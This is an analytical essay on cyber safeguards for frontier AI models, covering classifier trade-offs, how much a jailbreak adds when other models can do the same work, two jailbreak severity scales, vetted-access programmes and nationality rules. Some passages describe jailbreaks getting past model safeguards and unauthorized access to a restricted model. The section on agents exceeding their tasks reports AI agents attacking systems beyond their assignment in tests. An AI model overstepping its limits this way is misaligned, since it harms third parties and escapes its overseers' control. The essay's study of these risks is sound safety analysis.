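A classifier can be worth having even if 98% of its blocks are mistakes, because a missed attack can do more harm than a mistaken block. A blocked defender can reword the request, accept an answer from an older model, try another company's product or do the work by hand. A missed attack may destroy the victim's business, and one on a hospital may do much greater harm. Anthropic used this reasoning for Fable 5's biology filter, accepting many false positives because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

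Cyberattacks are seldom catastrophic in that sense, but one attacker can reach many victims. The Chinese-linked campaign that used Claude in 2025 had about 30 targets, including chemical manufacturers, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. China's embassy rejected the attribution as "unfounded speculation". Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, even though the safeguards had failed seriously.

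Invented numbers can show how large the difference in harm has to be. Suppose the developer can cut the share of legitimate requests it blocks from 5% to 1% only by raising the threshold, which also lowers the share of malicious requests it blocks from 99% to 95%. The change spares 39,960 legitimate requests and lets through 40 more malicious ones, or 999 spared requests for each extra one missed. If a block takes up ten minutes of a defender's time on average, 999 blocks take up about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work. The stricter setting is better only if the average missed request does more damage than the loss of that month's work.

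Most malicious requests that get through probably achieve little, but a few could cost millions, and those few would determine the average. The harm from blocking a defender's request varies in the same way. Ten minutes of lost time is a reasonable estimate for somebody who rewords a question about a firewall, but too low for a team trying to get an intruder out of its network.

Many defenders whose requests are blocked can switch to another model. *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité*, an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes an informal comparison by Anna Pham of the security firm Huntress. She gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Claude was faster, but Kimi found a technical clue that Claude had missed. One task proves little about either model, but the result suggests that a blocked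 analyst can sometimes switch without losing quality.

Other defenders can't switch so easily. Hugging Face already had powerful computers and people who run models for a living. When a commenter under its disclosure asked what a small company without them should do, the reply was that GLM-5.2 runs on four compact machines. The company would still have to buy those machines and set them up before the attack. Some employers also forbid unapproved tools. A government can also ban the alternative. If the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused, as Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*.

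Missed flaws are harder to notice than slower work, because a team that scans its code with a weaker model never learns what the stronger one would have found. Those flaws stay open to attackers. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, so defenders may lose little when Fable 5 passes that work to Opus 4.8. They can lose more when searching for unknown flaws, where Mozilla's engineer saw a big gain from one version of Mythos to the next.

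### Data that would weigh the two

Developers already have much of the data needed to compare these harms. They could report how many requests from security teams they block, separately for tasks such as log analysis and malware analysis, including the requests they block on purpose, which Anthropic's false-positive figures leave out. Outside experts could read a random sample of blocked requests and estimate how many were malicious. They would also have to read a sample of requests that got through to estimate how many malicious ones the developer missed.

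Such counts would still not show what happened after each request. Surveys or usage records could show whether a blocked defender got an answer on the second try, used another model or gave up, and how long that took. For missed attacks, investigators would have to trace what the model contributed to real break-ins, which is difficult when victims don't report them and attackers use several tools.

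An experiment could more directly measure how safeguards affect defenders. The organisers of a competition like the one Scale AI studied could randomly give half the teams a model with its usual safeguards and the other half the same model with fewer safeguards. They could compare how quickly each group found intruders and how many of its systems stayed online. Sherman similarly asks for tests based on the experience of security workers. A competition can't reproduce the stakes of a real attack, but it would show whether a refusal delays a team by ten minutes or causes it to lose its whole network.

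## How much a jailbreak adds when other models can do the same work

Blocking a defender's request is justified only if the block also keeps something from attackers. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a jailbreak of a well-guarded model gives them little, and the safeguard mostly hinders defenders. Anthropic relied on this argument in June when it called Amazon's bypass minor, and developers have since built it into two scales for rating jailbreaks. The argument is sound, but it depends on a comparison between models that is easy to get wrong.

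Suppose a thief wants a script that copies every invoice from the shop. A free scanner might point out the missing check, and a model without safeguards might write the script. The capability gain from a jailbreak is what it lets the thief do beyond what those tools already allow. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the attacker's position to a ladder with missing rungs, only some of which AI supplies. On this view, testers should measure how much closer a model brings a credible attacker to doing harm, much as NIST's guidelines on misuse recommend. An alarming answer may add nothing if the attacker already had it, so the same answer can help a novice a lot without helping an expert.

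### Anthropic's test of Amazon's findings

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It says that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including those three, GPT-5.4 and four older or smaller Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5).

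Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so any demonstration it can write is probably simple. Kimi K2.7 matters most to the argument because anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. The other seven models are closed, so they help an attacker only if their safeguards allow the request or the attacker can get past them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether those safeguards were on during the tests, how many attempts each model needed, or whether the testers told the models where to look.

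### Flaws outside the test

Two models finding the same few flaws is weak evidence that they are equally good at finding flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker model finds 80% of the flaws that Fable 5 finds. If a report lists five of Fable 5's discoveries, picked at random, the weaker model has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of finding all five. The two models would then look equal, but the flaws the weaker one misses probably include the most obscure ones, which are valuable to an attacker because nobody has patched them.

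According to Katie Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used published vulnerabilities and flaws they had planted themselves, rather than a random selection. A published flaw may have been in a model's training data, and a planted flaw is probably easier to spot than one that has survived years of expert review. Both effects would make weaker models look closer to Fable 5 than they are.

The researchers may also have got less out of Fable 5 than their technique allows. Somebody could try the same prompts on a harder target, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduce the abilities of strong Claude models. Anthropic answers that this technique opened up only routine defensive work, and Fable 5's classifiers might well have stopped anything more ambitious. A better test would apply the technique to targets on which the weaker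 models fail and count how often Fable 5 succeeds, but the announcement doesn't describe one.

### Speed, cost and reliability

Two models can both be capable of a task even if one succeeds far less often. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 built a working exploit in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. If tries are independent, an attacker would need about 11 on average with Opus 4.8 and 1.1 with Mythos 5. That difference may not matter much when a program can check whether the exploit works, since the extra tries take only computing time. A cheap model can then make up for a low success rate with more tries, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models are much cheaper to run than the leading closed ones.

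Failures matter more on a live network, where each one may alert the defenders. Suppose an intrusion takes five consecutive steps, each as hard as the Firefox exploit, and the attacker gets one chance at each. A model that succeeds at each step 88.4% of the time would complete all five in about 54% of intrusions, while one that succeeds 8.8% of the time would do so in about one in 190,000. A test that recorded only whether each model could do each step at all would show no difference between them.

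False alarms also make a model less useful to an attacker. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that produces many outputs scores lower if only some of them work, because the attacker still needs an expert to sort them. Assessors should apply the same rule to the models they use for comparison. If Kimi K2.7 finds a real flaw but lists it among 50 false ones, it has not done the same work as a model that reports only the real one.

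### A level that nobody chose

Measuring each model against the rest can make it look as if no company is responsible for a problem they all share. Suppose three companies each sell a model that will write the thief's script after a jailbreak. Each company can truthfully say that jailbreaking its own model adds nothing, because the thief could use either of the others. But if all three fixed their safeguards, the thief would have to write the script without these models.

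The accepted level can also rise gradually. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers treat a model as adding nothing significant if it is at most 10% more capable than the best one already available. After eight such releases, the best public model could be more than twice as capable as the one at the start (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1), though nobody decided to allow a doubling. A developer could reveal this increase by also comparing each new model with the tools that existed on a fixed earlier date.

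If a jailbreak is judged by what it adds to existing tools, weak safeguards at one company lower the standard for the others too. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of developing a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at $24 in the cyber domain alone. Some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. If Grok counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of any model no more capable than Grok adds almost nothing. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* instead concludes that all developers have to meet a minimum standard, because attackers will move to the weakest model. That conclusion is better for closed models, because xAI can still fix Grok. Open-weight models and free scanners are a firmer baseline for measuring what a jailbreak adds, because nobody can recall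 them.

Fixed thresholds can limit the drift. OpenAI used one when it studied the risks of releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy to be as good at hacking as they could make it, since a malicious user might do the same. They compared the copy with other companies' models and with OpenAI's o3, which fell below the "High" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. The copy did worse than o3. A rival's release can't change that result, though it can change how gpt-oss compares with the best open-weight model.

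Other developers have similar thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member company has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats. Under these frameworks, a model that reaches a set level of capability needs more safeguards if it could otherwise enable serious harm. But judging what a model enables also requires a baseline for comparison, and the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question.

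### How long a safeguard keeps its value

Open-weight models limit how long a closed model's safeguards can make a difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at the time of AISI's tests. Hugging Face turned to this model when hosted models refused to help. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In another comparison, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

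AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks SaferAI gave it, so an attacker who runs it may not need a jailbreak.

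If the lag holds, an open-weight model would match April 2026's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. One would match Mythos 5, and so an unfiltered Fable 5, between October 2026 and January 2027. These dates may be too early. AISI measured the lag against models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Open-weight developers could take longer to match a jump that large. Good results on narrow tasks also don't guarantee that a model can carry out a long intrusion.

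Even so, a safeguard on a closed model is best seen as delaying attackers by some months. The delay is useful if defenders spend it finding and patching the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to find, which is why they get Mythos early. A universal jailbreak shortens the delay for any attacker who finds one. An attacker who finds one in the first week has months of access to abilities that others still lack, unless the developer notices. A jailbreak that first appears half a year after launch may add almost nothing.

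Once open-weight models have caught up with a skill, blocking it barely hinders attackers but still hinders defenders as much as before. Developers should then stop blocking that skill, as Anthropic did with source-code searches in July, though it was comparing its models with closed ones as well. They still need safeguards for whatever the newest model can do that open-weight models can't. If the frontier advances at a steady pace, that set of skills shrinks in proportion to open-weight models' lag behind the frontier. The midpoint of AISI's range for that lag has fallen from 8 months to 5.5 since 2025, which would mean the set has shrunk by about a third.

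### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's system for rating software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Forum's version in detail and calls the two documents strikingly similar. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the framework.

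| What assessors score | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain: 0 for nothing beyond existing tools, 4 for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Capability gain: 0 for nothing beyond existing models and tools, 3 for roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth: 0 if it works on a single vulnerability, higher for many targets or kinds of attack | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
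| How little work an attack then takes | Ease of weaponization: low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, high if it works on the first or second try | Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert has to steer the model, 3 if a novice can start an automated attack |
| How easily others can get the technique | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
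| Overall rating | Five levels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

Under both scales, assessors add up the four scores. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It also separates expertise in hacking, which capability gain covers, from expertise in handling language models, which ease of weaponization covers. A jailbreak that takes great skill to operate might still give a professional hacker something new, and would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

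Capability gain outweighs the other scores in both systems. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with no gain is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. In the Forum's framework, according to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces a better attack than theirs. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still do harm, and that developers should deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

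Assessors seem to score the two ends of the Forum's capability-gain axis against different baselines, if that description is accurate. They give a zero by comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, but a three by comparing it with the same model without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a model that is only slightly better than its rivals could arguably get either score. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem because it defines its top score by what the output does for experts.

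### Amazon's technique under both scales

If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's technique has a capability gain of zero, which makes it CJS-0 under Anthropic's draft and gives it the lowest rating under the Forum's framework.

The other three scores would not all be low, though they don't change the result while the gain is zero. The technique worked on more than one program, so its breadth is above zero, but it covers only one kind of task, finding and fixing flaws. Moussouris thought it was easy, but the researchers took several manual steps to get from the patches to scripts, which suggests a middling score for ease. News reports described the approach within days, so it deserves a high score for discoverability.

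If officials were right that the technique gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities, the technique's capability gain would be 4 on Anthropic's scale and 3 on the Forum's. Its breadth score would also rise, since Mythos can carry out many unrelated kinds of attack, and the overall rating would be high or critical on both scales. The June dispute was therefore almost entirely about one of the four scores. A shared scale would have helped both sides see that, but not which score was correct.

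The gain is harder to score when weaker models can find the same flaws but take ten times as long. An assessor might give it a zero or a one. Under Anthropic's draft, the other three scores count only if the gain is above zero, so a one-point difference could raise a public and easy technique by several levels. The ceiling in the Forum's framework should make that jump smaller.

### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

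A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, as the Log4Shell example shows. Log4Shell was a flaw in a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to record events. Attackers could take control of a server by getting it to record a certain kind of text. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have had a high capability gain. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today.

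The 2021 case also shows why Anthropic lets reviewers raise a rating. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth under both scales, which would lower its total even though it had found one of the most serious software flaws on record. Reviewers could raise the rating because of that single discovery. They can also raise a rating if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

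The rule against lowering a rating makes sense only within a single assessment, because what attackers can do without the jailbreak keeps changing. A jailbreak that was critical in 2021 would need a new assessment before anyone could call it harmless, so every rating should carry a date. A rating of zero means only that the attacker could have managed without the jailbreak, so victims may still be in danger. An organisation that never installed the Log4Shell patch is still exposed, and a jailbroken model could still help someone break in.

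### Objections and the consultation

Neither scale specifies who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave and his co-authors complain that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, decide alone when to update safeguards, and never guarantee that they will act. They add that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Gleave has better access than most researchers because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. With a common scale, a developer would at least have to say which score it disputes. But a developer that runs the comparison with other models can still choose the models, the tasks and the number of attempts. Ben Hayum's proposal for CNAS would have government testers run the comparison instead.

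Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft says people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A jailbroken chatbot that can only write text is less dangerous than one connected to a company's customer records. The two scales rate a technique before anyone knows where an attacker will use it, so a company that runs AI agents would still have to assess its own exposure.

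The bounty company 0DIN leaves the baseline out altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a formula that gives a score from 0 to 10:

10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of AI companies, models and subject areas on which the technique works, and fidelity is the average quality of the results. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. It would get the same score even if every answer were already available from a free scanner, although Anthropic would then rate it CJS-0. The formula is a reasonable way to measure how general a weakness is, which matters to the people who have to repair it, but a government can't use it to judge whether the weakness is dangerous.

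Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with two decades of experience scoring software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, but attackers never exploit many of the severe ones. Security teams therefore also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and a decision method called SSVC, which produces an instruction such as "act now" or "track". Both jailbreak scales combine severity and likelihood into one number. A devastating jailbreak that is hard to obtain could therefore get the same total as a mild one that is public, even though a developer might want to respond to them quite differently.

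The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 of the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. According to Kumari, the Forum plans to test the framework against different jailbreaks while refining it.

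## Deciding by who the user is

If a developer applies the same classifier and threshold to everyone, blocking fewer defenders means letting more attackers through. Vetted access, which gives identified and approved users a model with fewer restrictions, avoids some of this trade-off. An approved penetration tester gets the script for the invoice shop, while the filter stays just as strict for everyone else.

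The benefit depends on how many attackers get approved or take over an approved account. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 of them malicious, and its filter blocks 5% of legitimate requests and 99% of malicious ones. The developer approves users who together send half of the legitimate requests, and turns the filter off for them. The table compares this with loosening the filter for everyone, so that it blocks 1% of legitimate requests and 95% of malicious ones.

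| Arrangement | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests answered | Legitimate requests spared per extra malicious one answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter for everyone | 49,950 | 10 | – |
| Looser filter for everyone | 9,990 | 50 | 999 |
| Vetting, with 2% of malicious requests coming from approved accounts | 24,975 | About 30 | About 1,260 |
| Vetting, with 0.2% coming from approved accounts | 24,975 | About 12 | About 12,600 |

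If 2% of malicious requests come from approved accounts, vetting is only slightly better than a looser filter, and above about 2.5% it is worse. At 0.2%, vetting is more than ten times better. The table doesn't account for the harm each request could do, which may be greater if approved users get a more dangerous model. It also leaves out the deterrent effect of approved users having to give the developer their names, which should put off some attackers. Nobody knows the real percentage, because developers can count only the misuse they detect.

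### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chooses Glasswing members mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme began in April with about 50 partners. On 2 June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most partners, the company estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, but the announcement doesn't list them. Anthropic also declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't judge the selection.

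Members first used Mythos Preview and then Mythos 5. They can use it to find flaws, write patches and simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic says the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic's 30-day records also cover members' traffic.

The figure of about 200 members dates from just before the withdrawal in June. After that, only a list of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 at first. Anthropic also planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program to give many more organisations Mythos-level help with specific defensive tasks.

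### Trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI has given access to far more people, with lighter checks at the lowest level. It began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added levels for users who offered more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reported that the expansion would include thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. By November, OpenAI still gave the number of participants only as "thousands".

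OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels the programme has had since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cyber requests. It is meant for most defenders, who need to find flaws, analyse malware or respond to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including writing exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

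Blue removes less than its description suggests, because the model itself still refuses many requests. OpenAI tested how often each version answered requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
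| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI chose the requests, and they cover only the most sensitive work, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how well Blue handles malware analysis. But a penetration tester whose work includes such requests gains almost nothing from Blue and has to qualify for Red. Even approved researchers who used the earlier specialist model complained of persistent refusals.

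On OpenAI's application form, organisations state who they are and what work they want the access for. Their government identity documents and basic business information are then checked. The terms allow only authorised defensive work by the customer's own staff. Customers may not share their credentials, must report suspected misuse immediately, and can lose access whenever OpenAI considers it necessary. OpenAI monitors use and, since 1 September, has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key (a small physical device).

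OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more tightly. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that advanced cyber work would at first be open only to a small group of testers, and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. A spokesperson told Fortune that the testers are individuals and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

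On 5 November OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialist successor for Daybreak Red. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI rates this model Critical, as it does Astra, and restricts its riskiest tools to approved network addresses. To use those tools, someone who stole a Red user's login would also have to connect through that user's network.

### What an identity check can miss

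An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person, but not what that person intends to do. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that Max Justicz, a robotics start-up's technology chief and a security hobbyist, says he joined Daybreak Blue simply by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine code in which he had once found a flaw. Within two hours, the model found a severe flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported it, and the maintainers issued a patch.

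His case is good evidence for admitting people without security jobs, since a stricter check might have excluded him and left the flaw unfixed. But a criminal with a clean record and a valid licence could presumably have joined the same way and kept the discovery secret. The check still gives investigators a name if they later trace an attack to the account.

Outsiders can also gain access without approval. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used the model regularly, though reportedly not for attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on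 its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Vetting Glasswing's members could not have prevented this, because the leak came through a contractor.

David Lindner, head of information security at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. He is probably right, because small individual risks add up across that many people. To use invented numbers, if each of 3,000 people independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of leaking access or losing control of an account, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 95%. With 300 people, it is about 26%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but a leak to an online chat group is weak evidence of that.

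Hardware keys and approved network addresses make stolen passwords much less useful. They do little against a dishonest employee, who has the key and connects from an approved network. To catch one, developers depend on monitoring, which is harder on these accounts because approved users are supposed to write exploits and test break-ins.

No attack by an approved user of either programme appears to have been publicly reported. That is mildly reassuring, but the programmes are less than a year old, and a careful insider would try to hide the model's role.

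### Defenders outside the programmes

There is better evidence that vetting leaves out people who need the tools. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 did, Glasswing's 200 members would be one in 500 of them. Glasswing focuses on attacks that could affect millions, which is sensible when places are scarce but excludes the invoice shop and most hospitals.

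Volunteer maintainers are harder to accommodate. According to OpenAI, open-source code underlies an estimated 70–90% of modern software, and small teams with little time or money maintain many of the most important projects. A maintainer may have no employer to vouch for them and no budget for the model. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. In September OpenAI promised defenders of essential services $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Maintainers whose code those services use would benefit only if OpenAI counted them as defenders too.

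Small firms may also hesitate over the contract. If anyone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the programme's rules, the customer has to cover OpenAI's resulting liability to third parties, without the usual limits. This gives customers a strong reason to protect their accounts. A bank can probably afford that risk, but a three-person security firm might decide not to apply.

One way to serve such organisations is through companies that already protect them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how approved partners such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture use the company's cyber models on their customers' behalf. The customer never gets direct access to the model. The partner knows whether the customer owns the systems under test, which a classifier can't determine from a request. This should help a hospital that already has a security provider,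 but not the volunteer who can't pay for one.

Applications also take time that a defender under attack doesn't have. Hugging Face and the company behind OpenCode got access to OpenAI's programme only after models had refused to help them. OpenAI warns on its application form that mistakes or missing information can delay approval. Developers could approve likely victims in advance. A victim could also call in a security company that is already approved, which may be faster than applying for its own access.

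Defenders who plan around a model they've been approved to use have no guarantee that it will stay as useful. Justicz told Fernholz that OpenAI seemed to have recently weakened Daybreak Blue's ability to find flaws, though his impression doesn't prove that it did.

### When the agent exceeds its task

Vetting covers the person who gives a model its instructions, but an AI agent may do things that person never asked for. If a penetration tester has permission to attack one server and the agent moves on to another company's server, the tester is still honest, but that company suffers the same harm as it would from a malicious user. The July attack on Hugging Face had no malicious user, since the agents were in a test run by OpenAI.

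OpenAI later built a test with decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the hard task they were given. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Daybreak Blue turns off some, but not all, of Sol's safeguards, so approved users may have been running a version more likely to attempt such attacks than the public version.

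The specialist models have improved too. In a test of this kind, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Business Today. That is about one violation in 1,400 runs, down from one in 18. At the newer model's rate, a security team that ran 1,000 such tasks would still have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. Ordinary work should lead to fewer violations than a test designed to provoke them, but OpenAI ran these tests itself, and real networks may provoke violations in ways it didn't think of.

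Limiting what an agent can reach is more dependable than relying on it to behave well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes a new OpenAI product for testing web applications that runs its agents in isolated environments and uses a separate review to control which applications they can contact. OpenAI encourages customers who run their own agents to take similar precautions and to let an automated reviewer check risky actions first. These precautions would be just as useful if the user were dishonest, provided the user couldn't turn them off.

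### Nationality as a test

In June the US government used a much cruder test, the user's nationality. Its order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

A network address shows roughly where a computer is, so it can't distinguish a French engineer in Texas, whom the order covered, from an American colleague in the same office. Business users are even harder to check because many requests come from a customer's software or through another company's cloud platform, so Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which employee. OpenAI can check identity documents because people apply in advance and wait for approval. Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship from all its users within a few hours, and a driving licence generally wouldn't have been enough.

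Nationality is also a poor indicator of intent. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or steal an American's account, while most of the people the order excluded had no connection with any such service. The government soon dropped the nationality test for foreign employees of the organisations on its approved list, judging them by where they worked instead.

Foreign defenders also protect Americans. Peter Swire, the former government adviser, told Scientific American that a collapse of major European banks would hurt the United States because American finance depends on its partners abroad. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency, Ukraine's digital ministry and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those the company has given access. OpenAI says Poland's emergency response team used its models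 to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. The team confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Those fixes protect anyone who installs them, including Americans. But the list consists of allied public bodies, and a small company in a country without such ties may find it much harder to get approved.

Swire compares the order with the US encryption controls of the 1990s. Companies could offer products at home that they could not freely export, until the Clinton administration relaxed many of the controls later in the decade. The comparison shows the harm of a national boundary, because in both cases foreign defenders had to use weaker tools while their systems remained connected to American ones.

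The comparison with encryption is weaker in other respects. Americans could go on using strong encryption in the 1990s, whereas in June they lost access to both models along with everyone else. Encryption software also ran on users' own computers, so nobody could recall a copy once it had left the country. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because users never had a copy, which makes controls on a hosted model much easier to enforce. Open-weight models are more like encryption software, and an order to Anthropic doesn't restrict them and may even increase demand for them. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that he feared the restriction would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers.

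### Why the public model still needs protection

Vetting controls who gets Mythos 5, but the same underlying model is available to everyone as Fable 5. Someone with a universal cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would have much of what a Glasswing member has, without having to apply. The public model therefore still needs jailbreak resistance, even with vetting in place.

OpenAI doesn't release its specialist models to the public, but its general model already has much of the same skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of exploit writing, while Sol did better on a harder one at the standard length. Someone who jailbroke Sol could therefore get much of what Daybreak Red offers.

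A developer could rely on vetting alone if it kept the capable model from the public entirely, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The public would then also lose the model's help with research, writing and ordinary programming. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5. Anthropic can reconcile the release with its earlier statement by saying that Fable 5 doesn't give the public those capabilities, but that is true only as long as the model's safeguards hold.

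Vetting makes strict public safeguards easier to justify. A wrongly blocked request does less harm if the defender can get the work done through an approved account, so the developer can keep a wide safety margin for everyone else. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards at launch to obstruct defenders more than it wanted, and planned to widen their access through Daybreak Blue. Defenders who can't get approved have no such alternative when the wider margin blocks their legitimate work.

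Approved accounts need safeguards too. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it could not rely on vetted access alone. An attacker can either jailbreak the public model or get hold of an approved account, so making one much harder achieves little if the other stays easy. The model refuses far fewer requests from a stolen Red account than from a stolen Blue one, so it makes sense for OpenAI to protect Red more heavily, even though each additional check makes it harder for legitimate researchers to join.
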